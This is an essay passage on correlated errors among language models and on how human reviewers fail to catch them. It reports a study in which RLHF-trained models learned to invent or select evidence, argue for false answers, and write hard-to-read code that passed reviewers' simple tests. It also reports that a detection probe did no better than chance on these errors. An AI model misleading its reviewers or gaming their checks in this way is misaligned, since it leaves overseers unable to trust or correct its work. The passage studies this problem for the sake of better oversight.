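Kim and colleagues' main measure covers only the second factor. The first, how often the second model is also wrong when the first model errs, may well fall as models improve. Suppose this rate is 70% in a weak pair and 45% in a strong pair. If we multiply these rates by the 52% and 74% figures, the weak pair misses 36% of the first model's errors and the strong pair misses 33%.

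Faulty answer keys may also exaggerate the trend. Both leaderboards in Kim and colleagues' study drew on MMLU, and Hao and colleagues note that MMLU contains mislabelled questions. When the key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer are counted as sharing an error. Such questions make up a larger share of the apparent errors of more accurate models.

Still, a more recent test found that shared errors remain common. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but a vote among them was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. The vote probably did worse than the best model partly because weaker models outvoted it.

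### What human reviewers miss

People are usually the last check, and training can make their job harder. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers that people are likely to approve. They trained one model with 7 billion parameters to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. Reviewers then judged answers from before and after this training, without knowing which was which. The reviewers had three minutes for each question about a passage and ten for each program.

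The training made reviewers more likely to approve the answers but barely improved their accuracy. On questions that both versions of the model got wrong, reviewers approved 41% of the answers before training and 65% afterwards. With a different reward, based on general user preferences, this approval rate rose from 47% to 70%. For programs, it rose by 18 percentage points.

Reviewers' comments helped explain why. The question-answering model had learned to select or invent evidence and to argue consistently for false conclusions. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and passed the simple tests that reviewers tended to write. This is not surprising, since Wen and colleagues had rewarded it for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, to imitate how reviewers check code. Misleading reviewers didn't require any intention to deceive, because training favoured mistakes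 they wouldn't notice.

An effect this large could cancel out the benefit of a more capable expert. In the earlier example, the small expert A made 300 errors and the larger expert B made 210. If reviewers missed 41% of A's errors and 65% of B's, they would miss about 123 of A's and 137 of B's.

But Wen and colleagues changed the training while accuracy stayed almost the same, so their result is better evidence that training objectives matter than that capability itself makes errors convincing. The models are also small and, like those in Zhou and colleagues' test of human checkers, old by late-2026 standards. Reviewers with more time might have done better.

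Wen and colleagues also tested an automated aid for reviewers, a probe that had been almost perfect at detecting flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them. On the unintended errors in their own study, the probe did no better than chance.

Mars argues that when a question is misdirected, reviewers need to know both fields to notice that the expert has applied the wrong one. That seems too strong for the fishing net, since anyone who asked about fishing would notice an answer about computers. The claim is more convincing when the answer stays on the subject but reasons about it wrongly. Mars's example is Metcalfe's law, a rule from telecommunications that a network's value grows with the square of its number of users. During the dot-com boom, people used it to value internet companies, where some connections are worth far more than others. The answers were about the right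 companies and the arithmetic was correct, so an investor would have needed to know why the rule worked for telephone networks to see that it didn't apply.
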